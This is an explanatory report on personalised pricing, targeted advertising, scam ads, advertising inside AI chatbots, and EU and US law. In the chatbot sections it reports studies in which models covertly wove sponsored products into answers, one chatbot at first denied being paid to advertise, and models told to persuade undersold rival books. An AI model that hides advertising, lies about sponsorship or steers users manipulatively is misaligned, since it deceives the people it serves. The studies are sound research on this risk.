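Whether such a discount harms anyone depends on what happens to the normal price. Suppose a shop has 100 potential customers for a detergent that costs it $10 a bottle. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $20, when 75 people buy. The shop then raises the price to $25 and sends the 60 most hesitant customers a code for $9 off.

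| Customers | Most they would pay | Price before | Price after | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 regulars | $26 | $20 | $25 | $200 loss |
| 35 hesitant | $20 | $20 | $16 | $140 gain |
| 25 very hesitant | $17 | $20 (don't buy) | $16 | $25 gain |

Sixty people gain and 40 lose, but together the customers are $35 worse off. The shop's profit rises from $750 to $960.

The price rise causes the harm. If the shop had kept the price at $20 and sent the same 60 people a code for $4 off, nobody would have lost anything, and its profit would still have risen to $760. But once the codes keep hesitant customers buying, the shop can earn another $200 by charging the regulars $25.

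Two studies with real data found a similar pattern. In one of them, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) ran pricing experiments with a large digital company. Personalised prices raised the company's expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers paid less than the single price, but total consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay, fell by 23%.

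The total benefit was 47% lower than at the company's original price. Most of that loss would have happened without personalisation, because the company had been charging less than it could. Judging by the figures, moving everybody to the best single price would have cut the benefit by about 31%.

*Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the second study, a simulation by the economists Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano that used a US supermarket's 2018 records on 20,748 loyalty-card holders. Personalised prices based on a year of purchases raised the simulated profit by 7.1% and left 84.1% of customers better off. Customers as a whole still lost, so the average loser must have lost more than five times what the average winner gained. The supermarket never charged these prices, and the simulation leaves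 out rival shops, which might have attracted the customers who faced higher prices.

Personalised pricing can make goods cheaper for poorer people, as its supporters argue, but it lowers prices for people who would otherwise not buy, and they aren't always poor. A parent without a car who needs nappies tonight may have to accept a high price, while a wealthy retiree has time to compare five shops. As Nordqvist notes, price sensitivity also depends on urgency and the available alternatives.

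Some limits on the data that companies may use could leave customers worse off. In Dubé and Misra's simulations, customers' total benefit didn't always fall as the company's data became more detailed.

### What investigators have found

"Surveillance pricing" is the FTC's term for using detailed personal data to target prices or offers. Its 2025 findings draw on documents from six companies that sell or advise on pricing tools: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, credit card issuers and online casinos.

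The documents are good evidence that such tools exist and that companies buy them. Several of the six companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%. But the FTC published only hypothetical examples, to protect trade secrets, so the findings don't identify any shop that charged a particular customer more because of personal data. Some of the six also objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

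When the FTC released the findings, its chair, Lina Khan, said that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set targeted prices. Two of the five commissioners voted against publication. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that staff should have finished the study and written a final report based on facts first. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the Trump administration later shelved the investigation.

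The Instacart tests provide direct evidence that shoppers were shown different prices, but not that the prices were personalised. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union had volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time. The researchers could use screenshots from 193 of the 437 participants. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. At one shop in Seattle, a box of crackers was $3.99 for 8% of the volunteers and $4.89 for 62%.

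The researchers found no statistically significant link between these prices and the volunteers' age, race, gender or income. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned prices to customers at random and used no personal data, although a sample of 193 people could miss a weak link.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the $17,424 such a household spends on groceries, about the same percentage as the gap between the most and least expensive baskets. A family would have to get the highest total nearly every time to pay that much more than a family that always got the lowest. If the prices were random, most families' gains and losses would partly cancel out.

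Instacart ended the tests in December 2025. The company said they had made some people question its prices and that this was "not okay" (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). But it had told the researchers that brands advertising on its service may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Under the FTC's use of the term, those discounts could count as surveillance pricing, even though random price tests don't. Joseph Nordqvist noted in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (2026), after a US Senate hearing on the subject that August, that businesses and researchers have no agreed definition.

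Random tests can also help sellers set personalised prices, because they show how different customers react when a price goes up. Dubé and Misra trained their pricing model on data from this kind of test.

### Different slogans for different groups

Language models also write different financial advertisements for different readers. In *Towards Equitable AI* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for financial products, aimed at 17 groups that differed in age, income, education, gender or marital status. For a savings product, ChatGPT wrote "Savings made easy, man-style!" for men, and a slogan for people earning $100,000 to $150,000 about how to "unlock the power" of their income.

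The researchers compared each group's slogans with slogans for people in general, using a statistical test that measures the largest gap between two distributions. With about 100 slogans per group, that gap has to reach roughly 19 percentage points to count as more than chance. The audit could therefore detect a clear difference in emphasis but might miss a subtle one.

A difference in wording isn't necessarily unfair, especially when the request names the audience. "Man-style" is silly, but it doesn't reduce the interest a man earns. It would be more serious if high earners read about investment returns while low earners read only about feeling secure, because the low earners would learn less about how to make their money grow. An audit could check for this by giving the model the same facts about an account each time and counting how many appear in the advertisements for each group.

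Bias in deciding who sees an advertisement could do more harm than bias in its wording. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested models that judge how well an advertisement matches a search. When they changed one detail at a time, such as the advertiser's identity or the language, both GPT-4o and a Qwen model trained for this task sometimes gave a different judgement.

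The researchers also wrote searches about jobs, housing and credit that mentioned different demographic groups. In some comparisons, the models' judgements followed common stereotypes, particularly about gender and occupation. If a model ranked a nursing job as more relevant to women and an engineering job as more relevant to men, some people would never see a job they could have applied for. But the tests measured only the models' judgements, so they don't show how often this happens to real users.

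### Advertising to a mood

Two of the FTC's examples, both hypothetical, involve stress. A parent who chooses fast delivery for infant formula may be in a hurry and care less about the price, and a company that sells health supplements could advertise stress relief to homeowners in a flooded area. The company can guess how a customer feels from her address and the news, without reading her messages.

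The best-known real case is a leaked Facebook document about advertising to young people in Australia and New Zealand, some of them still at school. The Australian, which reported on it in 2017, said the document described how Facebook could tell from posts and photos when these young people felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools to target people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data and had never been used to target advertisements. The document is evidence that the company studied young people's moods and thought advertisers would be interested, but not that anyone bought advertisements on that basis.

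Timing advertisements by mood can be harmless, as when a cinema advertises a comedy at the end of the working week. It is most dangerous when the mood weakens the judgement that the purchase requires. A frightened homeowner may struggle to judge whether a calming supplement works, and she can't easily find out afterwards, because she would probably have calmed down anyway.

### Children and teenagers

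Young children are easy to mislead. In 2004 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that children under eight don't understand that advertisements are meant to persuade them. Teenagers understand this, but they have less experience with money than adults.

In 2021 Meta stopped letting advertisers target under-18s by interests, and in 2023 it said that it would use only a teenager's age and location to choose advertisements. These rules can't protect a 14-year-old who gives a false date of birth. They also allow an advertiser to write in a style that appeals to teenagers, since that requires knowing only their age.

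In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it had designed its platforms to addict children. The case was not about advertising, but a child who spends longer on Instagram will also see more advertisements.

### Gambling and credit

In the FTC's gambling example, a visitor to a betting site hesitates on the home page or moves the cursor towards the tab's close button. The site then shows popular sporting events to persuade the visitor to stay and place a bet. This example too is hypothetical, although the companies in the study did have online casinos and sports betting firms as clients.

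In 2021 the New York Times reported on a British man who had given up gambling after heavy losses. Documents about him showed that the betting company Sky Bet's software had labelled him a customer to "win back", and that a model had estimated how much he would be worth to the company if he started again. After investigating the company's use of data, the ICO reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming in 2024 for sharing visitors' data with advertising companies before the visitors could consent. It found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused data to target vulnerable gamblers.

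A coffee shop can reasonably send a voucher to win back a customer who has stopped coming. If a casino does the same, the customer may be someone who is trying to stop gambling, and the software can't distinguish that person from one who has lost interest. A betting company could deal with this by never sending offers to people who stop suddenly after large losses, though it would lose some willing customers.

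People who are short of money are similarly valuable to lenders. In 2013 a US Senate committee found that data brokers sold lists of consumers with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The clients in the FTC's study included online marketplaces that offer lease-to-own goods to people who have trouble getting credit.

Changing the argument to suit the shopper can do more harm in advertisements for credit than in advertisements for detergent. Suppose a sofa costs $800 in cash, or $20 a week for 78 weeks. A shopper with savings sees "$800", while a shopper on a low income sees "Only $20 a week". Both lines are true, but the second shopper would pay $1,560. The lease might still be a reasonable choice if she has no other way to get a sofa, but the advertisement would be more useful to her if it also gave the total.

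A buyer's lack of experience can matter as much as a lack of money. The FTC describes a car dealership that could identify first-time buyers from their choices on an in-store screen, then promote particular financing rates to them. These buyers probably know less about the alternatives. The dealership could also use the same information to explain the loan more clearly.

### Scam advertisements after a click

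Personalisation can also expose people to more fraud. Users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to people's interests, according to internal Meta documents described in articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

A simplified auction with invented numbers shows how scam advertisements could reach people who have clicked on scams before. The platform multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. For a cautious user with a 1% chance of clicking, a scammer's $1 bid scores 1 cent and loses to an honest shop's bid, which scores 2 cents. For someone who has clicked on several scams and now has a 6% chance of clicking, the scammer's bid scores 6 cents and wins. If that person clicks again, the predicted chance rises further.

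The documents give an estimate of 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate advertisements and that the true figure was lower.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software correctly estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, Meta would ban none of them, and about 90 scammers would keep advertising. Banning all 100 would also remove about ten honest businesses, which is the best argument for a high threshold.

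Meta charged suspected scammers more to win an auction if they fell below the threshold for a ban. Stone said that in tests, reports of scams fell and revenue fell slightly. But this penalty may do least to protect the people most likely to click on scams. If it halved the scam's score in the example, the score for someone with a 3% chance of clicking would fall to 1.5 cents, and they would no longer see the scam. Someone with a 6% chance would still see it, because its score of 3 cents would still beat the honest shop's.

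In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertising. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped to create and refine such advertisements, and knowingly used account data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond. It adds that older people in particular have lost substantial sums. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the lawsuit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year.

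A class action filed the following month alleges more specifically that Meta directed people who had lost money in cryptocurrency scams to advertisements that falsely offered to recover it (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). These are allegations, but the mechanism is plausible, since the software treats a victim who searches for help and clicks on such offers as an interested customer.

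A platform could weaken this effect without predicting who is vulnerable. Whenever it removes an advertisement as a scam, it could warn the users who clicked on it and delete those clicks from their profiles, so that the clicks no longer count as a sign of interest.

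## What changes when a chatbot delivers the advertisement?

Someone who types "detergent for grass stains" into a search engine reveals little else. In a chat, the same person might add that the stains are on a school uniform, that the last product left a smell and that money is tight until Friday. An advertiser can then guess their needs and budget without a purchase history. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, a post on an industry analyst's blog, argues that a chat can show what people want in more depth than a single search because they refine their request as they go.

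A chatbot can also answer objections. A banner ad for a $20 detergent loses a reader who finds it too expensive, but a chatbot can reply that the bottle lasts for 50 washes, at 40 cents each. That may be useful information, or it may talk the reader out of a sensible decision to buy a $12 bottle.

The biggest difference is probably that people ask chatbots for advice. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults, about 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, warns that the answers rely on people's recollections and don't isolate the effect of any particular assistant.

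### Beside the answer or inside it

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to remove grass stains from a uniform. The chatbot explains how to soak it, and a box below the answer, marked "Sponsored", advertises EcoClean. The parent can ignore the box, and the advice would have been the same without it.

Alternatively, the answer itself could tell her to soak the uniform and then wash it with EcoClean, so she can't separate the advertisement from the advice. Because of the payment, the answer may also leave out useful facts, such as that the detergent she already has would work. A company could label this kind of advertisement too, but the label would apply to a sentence in the middle of advice she asked for.

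### A chatbot that slips in products

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, a study they later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that put products inside its answers. It looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. For each conversation, the system worked as follows:

1. The model assigned the conversation to one of 25 broad topics and then to one of 576 narrower ones, such as tourist destinations.
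2. It wrote a user profile from the person's messages, with guesses about demographics, interests and personality, and added to it as the chat went on.
3. The system picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an auction, and kept it until the topic changed. The full list had 6,556 products and brands.
4. The model received the product's description and web address, and worked the product subtly into its answer, in a way that suited the profile.

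When the researchers ran the system on 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, 433 of the answers included the product.

The researchers then recruited people for what they described as a study of chatbot personality. After exclusions, 179 participants remained, in six groups of 28 to 31. For each of the two models, one group used a chatbot without advertisements, one saw unlabelled advertisements, and one saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Clicking the link showed which products the chatbot had advertised and the profile it had written. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and the chatbots advertised products about eight times per conversation.

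In each advertising group, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One participant noticed mentions of Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot chose them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources.

The participants rated the chatbots on a seven-point scale before the researchers mentioned advertising. GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements scored best of all six groups for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, ahead of GPT-4o without advertisements. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the ratings give no sign that hidden advertising put people off GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 handled the products more clumsily, and its users were the most negative about the products.

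The "Sponsored" link lowered GPT-4o's scores on every measure, and participants found the labelled chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. GPT-4o with labelled advertisements still scored higher for helpfulness and credibility than GPT-4o without advertisements. About half of the participants shown the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Companies therefore have an incentive to hide advertisements, since participants trusted the chatbot less only when the advertisements were labelled.

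About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and most of them wanted it to stop. Tang and colleagues conclude that people should be able to control a chatbot's advertisements by asking it. The chatbot would then have to answer truthfully, but one participant complained that it had at first denied being paid to advertise.

Another participant, a teacher, asked for a cover letter and got one that praised the design service Canva in the teacher's voice. Anyone who sent such a letter would be advertising Canva to an employer without being paid.

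Every advertisement in the study was personalised, so the results can't show whether the profiles made any difference. The study also measured opinions but didn't test whether the chatbot led anyone to choose a product.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton measured people's choices in two experiments in January and February 2026, described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In the experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

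The last column of the table shows how well participants could tell which books the system had promoted. It is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
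| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The persuading chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by underselling the others. They added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, described the unsponsored books flatly, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. They also explained why the sponsored book suited that particular reader. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more caveats about the other books, more flat descriptions of them, or more personalisation. However, the models chose their own tactics, so these links don't prove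 that any one tactic caused people to choose the sponsored book.

The warning and the labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. Given the sample size, the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison isn't strictly randomised. Even if the true effect were 12 points, the labelled chatbot would still be far more persuasive than the search page. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had a sponsor but didn't take this into account when they judged the chatbot's arguments.

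It is less clear that the participants were worse off. The researchers offered them $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books had been sponsored, roughly one in seven of the people in the persuasion groups who had kept a book changed their minds.

This may be because the sponsored books were picked at random from a catalogue of popular titles, so they were as good as the others on average. In a real market, the highest bidder may be the seller with the largest profit margin. Choosing a free novel is also a low-stakes decision, but someone about to spend $800 on a sofa might argue back or check another site. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote a book to people likely to want it, which could make persuasion easier.

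### Bidding for a place in an answer

A company can sell the advertising box below a chatbot's answer through an ordinary auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant.

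As in Google's search auction, a lower bid can win. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for recipes, and a simple version of the auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score. A grocery delivery service that bids $3 and scores 0.8 beats a meal-kit company that bids $5 and scores 0.4, by 2.4 to 2.0. Because it is a second-price auction, the grocer pays just enough to match the runner-up's total, which is 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 per click.

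An advertisement inside a chatbot's answer is harder to sell because there is no fixed space. The chatbot could mention one product or four, in a sentence or a paragraph, and each mention affects how readers see the others. Some proposed systems choose the advertisers first and then write the answer. Others write several answers and hold an auction to choose among them, which is slow and expensive.

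Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, propose training the chatbot to take bids into account as it writes. The researchers work for Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Their model receives the user's question and profile, all the candidate advertisements and their bids. During training, each answer gets a score:

score = b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ − penalty

Here b is an advertiser's bid and f is the predicted chance that the user will click on its advertisement in this answer. The penalty applies to answers with too many advertisements or formatting errors. The model writes five answers to each question, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like the one with the highest score. Training also discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

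Suppose each answer is scored by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the chance of a click. An answer featuring a suitcase, with a bid of 80 and a 20% chance of a click, scores 16. An answer featuring a backpack, with a bid of 30 and a 50% chance, scores 15. The model learns to recommend the suitcase, although the user is more than twice as likely to click on the backpack.

Real records of clicks inside chatbot answers weren't publicly available, so Zhao and colleagues used simulated consumers. They created 3,000 synthetic user profiles with demographics and interests, and a language model wrote five questions for each. The same model then determined which of 100 real advertisements each user would click on. Higher bids didn't bring an advertiser more clicks before training, but they did after three rounds of it.

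The trained model earned 60% more per question than the best rival method and inserted 2.4 advertisements per answer instead of 3.3. All these results come from simulated clicks, so the model's 76% click-through rate does not predict how often real people would click.

The score does not reward accuracy or good advice. The researchers kept the model from changing the advertisements' titles, and they note that a company could add terms for accuracy and trust to the score. The company would then have to decide how much revenue to give up for each, much as Baidu did with its search advertisements.

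### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has chosen to put advertisements in a box below ChatGPT's answer. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August they had reached more than 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026) reports an expansion to another 26 countries in October. That month OpenAI introduced a format that shows pictures of products while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

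OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that advertisements don't influence answers and run on systems separate from the chat model. Those systems still use the conversation to choose advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets several messages to work out what the user wants, and also runs the ad auction.

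What the system can use depends on the user's plan and settings:

| Plan or setting | Advertisements | What the system can use to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Go, personalisation and memory on | Yes | Current chat, past chats, memories, past reactions to advertisements, general location and language |
| Free or Go, past chats and memory off | Yes | The same, without past chats and memories |
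| Free or Go, personalisation off | Yes | Current chat, general location and language |
| Temporary Chat | No | Nothing |
| Free with advertisements off | No | Nothing, but the user gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu | No | Nothing |

OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT without personalisation in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI selects these advertisements using only the current chat, the user's rough location and the device, and that it will ask users before personalising any.

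OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to people who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18. It also keeps advertisements out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and it doesn't accept political advertising. These protections depend on software classifying people and conversations correctly. The software could, for example, misclassify a message about sleeping badly since a divorce as a question about mattresses.

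Advertisers don't see chats, memories or names, and receive only totals such as views and clicks. They can still learn something from a click, as they can with other tailored advertisements. An advertiser could write one context hint about moving house and another about having a baby, and put a different tracking code in each link. The code would then suggest which topic the person who clicked had been discussing, although OpenAI says that hints don't guarantee which conversations an advertisement appears in.

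OpenAI has loosened some of the limits since the launch. In February, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) restricted the test to logged-in adults and promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". In August, OpenAI listed "custom audiences" among its tools, a term that on other platforms usually means a list of people an advertiser already knows. By October, the help page also covered ads for logged-out users. The central promise, that answers stay independent, has not changed.

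Users can't easily check that promise, because a recommendation for an advertiser's product may simply be good advice. An outside auditor could ask the chatbot the same thousand shopping questions from free accounts with advertisements on and from free accounts with them off. If the chatbot recommended current advertisers more often to the accounts with advertisements on, payment would be the likely reason.

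OpenAI is also testing a format that can answer objections. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking on a business's advertisement. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. The article also says that OpenAI is introducing a tool that adapts an advertisement's wording to the conversation.

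Someone who clicks through to a Sponsored Agent has at least chosen to talk to a seller, as they would in a shop. The Princeton results suggest that the label alone won't make the agent much less persuasive, so the risk of manipulation depends a good deal on what the business may tell it to do. The agent can be useful if it explains which sofa fits through a narrow door, but if it were instructed to find fault with every cheaper sofa, it would be using the tactics that Salvi and colleagues observed.

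### Google, Meta and assistants without advertising

Google shows advertisements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its chat-style search. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a personal guide to the industry, these advertisements come from campaigns that advertisers already run, as do those in Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Google matches its advertisements to both the user's search and the generated answer. Because AI Mode is part of Google Search, questions asked there can enter the activity record that Google uses to personalise advertisements. Google's rules bar advertisers from targeting people by sensitive traits such as health problems or religion. Users can turn off personalisation in their account settings but will still see advertisements.

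Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees an advertisement for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. Users elsewhere can adjust which advertisements they see, but Meta announced no setting that fully excludes their AI chats from the selection. The connection to a chat is harder to notice than when an advertisement appears below the chatbot's answer, because the advertisement may appear days later in a different app.

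Some companies have decided against showing advertisements. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would carry no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, experimented with advertisements and has since dropped them.

A company whose assistant carries no advertisements can still have a commercial interest in what people buy. If the company took a 3% commission on sales, an $800 sofa would earn it $24, as much as six advertisement clicks at $4 each. It would then have a reason to make the assistant favour shops that pay commission.

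## What does the law require, and do labels and opt-outs work?

Legislators wrote most advertising law before software could write a different advertisement for each customer. A company therefore has to check its advertisements against separate rules on what they claim, whose data they use, how they persuade and what prices they offer.

### The claims made to Alice

Alice's persona places her in Western Europe. If she were a real customer in an EU country, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 would protect her. It prohibits claims that are false, or true but presented in a way that is likely to deceive, if they are likely to change what people decide to buy. Authorities and courts can order a seller to prove its factual claims, and the seller is responsible for them even if a model wrote them.

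The test is normally how an average consumer would understand the advertisement. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission wrote that the test for a highly personalised practice can instead be how it affects the one person it targets. Under that test, a seller that tailors its copy to anxious people can't defend it by saying that most people would have ignored it.

The table applies EU and US law to the Surf Excel advertisement that Sakhinana and colleagues generated, its Facebook version, and the limited-time offer that the model suggested adding.

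| Element | EU law | US law | What the seller would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eco-Friendly Cleaning" | Illegal without recognised excellent environmental performance or a clear explanation | Probably deceptive without an explanation | An official ecolabel or a specific, proven benefit |
| "Real Family Stories" | Legal if real customers told them | The same | Records of who said what |
| "Thousands of families who trust Surf Excel" | Legal if the seller can prove it | The same | Sales figures or a survey |
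| "Without breaking the bank" | Probably legal as vague praise, unless the price is unusually high | The same | A price comparison, to be safe |
| "Shop Now" | Legal for adults, but sellers may not directly urge children to buy | Legal | Nothing |
| Limited-time offer | Legal if the deadline is real | The same | An offer that really ends |

The biggest problem is the phrase "eco-friendly", which a 2024 directive gives as an example of an environmental claim that is too general. The directive required EU countries to apply stricter rules on such claims from 27 September 2026. A detergent with the EU Ecolabel might be able to use the phrase. Otherwise the seller would have to say clearly in the same advertisement what it means, for example that the bottle is made entirely of recycled plastic, and be able to prove it.

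The advertisement's leaves and water droplets are harder to judge, because the ban on general environmental claims covers only written and spoken ones. Pictures can also be environmental claims, but an authority would have to show that these ones mislead people. The email's promise of "a positive impact on the planet" is even harder to defend than "eco-friendly", because doing laundry uses water and energy however good the detergent is.

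In the United States, the FTC's Green Guides advise against unexplained claims of this kind because sellers are unlikely to be able to prove everything such claims imply. The guides aren't binding, but the FTC can sue over a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision.

The family stories would be illegal if the model invented them. EU law bans fake reviews and endorsements. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans testimonials from people who don't exist, including those invented by AI, and carries penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

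Invented customers may already be common in advertising. Fortune (2026) reported on research suggesting that 73 of the top 100 creators in partnership advertisements on Meta for Temu, an online shop, were probably fake. The top creator in the UK and Europe, "Ya Lili", promoted a shower scrubber. It is unclear whether Temu knew or was itself scammed.

Regulators enforce these rules. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over its game Fortnite, which had urged children to "Get it now" and used misleading countdown timers. In 2025 Italy fined the company that runs fashion retailer Shein's European website €1 million for misleading environmental claims.

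The law is less clear about when the maker of a writing tool is responsible. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed customer reviews from very little information. The agency cancelled its order against the company in December 2025, after a change of leadership, saying the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Advertisers that publish fake reviews are still liable.

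### Using a real customer's data

A company needs a legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent, to use a real woman's personal data to match her to Alice's advertisement. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that neither Meta's contract with users nor its commercial interests could justify personalised advertising without their consent. A separate EU rule normally requires consent for advertising cookies.

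A shop may not need consent to advertise to its own customers based on what they have bought. But customers can object to direct marketing at any time, and the shop must then stop using their data for it, including for any related profiling. It can't refuse by arguing that its business interests matter more.

Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, used the UK version of this right against Meta. The company argued that its advertisements weren't direct marketing because advertisers targeted groups of at least 100 people, not individuals. The ICO disagreed. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data to target her with advertisements. Meta's argument would be even weaker for an advertisement that a model wrote for one person.

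The GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover data that reveals such a trait only indirectly. A company that infers diabetes from a purchase of test strips may therefore be handling health data.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms such as Facebook. It bans them from showing advertisements based on profiling with these sensitive kinds of data, even if the user consents. It also bans them from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

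A platform may not target people because it has inferred that they have depression, which counts as sensitive data. Spending power and ordinary sadness don't count, so the rule on sensitive data doesn't stop a platform from inferring that someone is short of money or has had a bad week. The platform would still need a legal basis for using the data.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have passed their own, and these typically let people opt out of targeted advertising based on their activity across different companies' websites and apps. In California, a browser can automatically send an opt-out request to every site a person visits through a signal called Global Privacy Control. Since January 2026, Californians have also been able to submit a single request for all registered data brokers to delete their data, and brokers had to begin acting on these requests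 in August.

These laws mostly leave a company free to use what customers do on its own site. A Californian who opts out may no longer see an advertisement on a news site for the shoes she looked at in an online shop, but the shop can still show her "Rough week? You deserve these" on its own pages.

### Banned methods of persuasion

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities among nine prohibited practices. Both bans took effect in February 2025. An advertising system breaks the ban on manipulation only if all of the following are true:

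- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads them to a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but the system must still materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

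The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday advertising. A false deadline that persuades someone to buy $90 shoes is deceptive, but losing $90 would rarely count as significant harm. The sofa lease that costs $1,560 instead of $800 is a stronger case if the seller aims it at people in financial trouble. The Commission gives a similar example in its 2025 guidelines on the bans, in which software directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in poor postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. The Commission also says that personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative.

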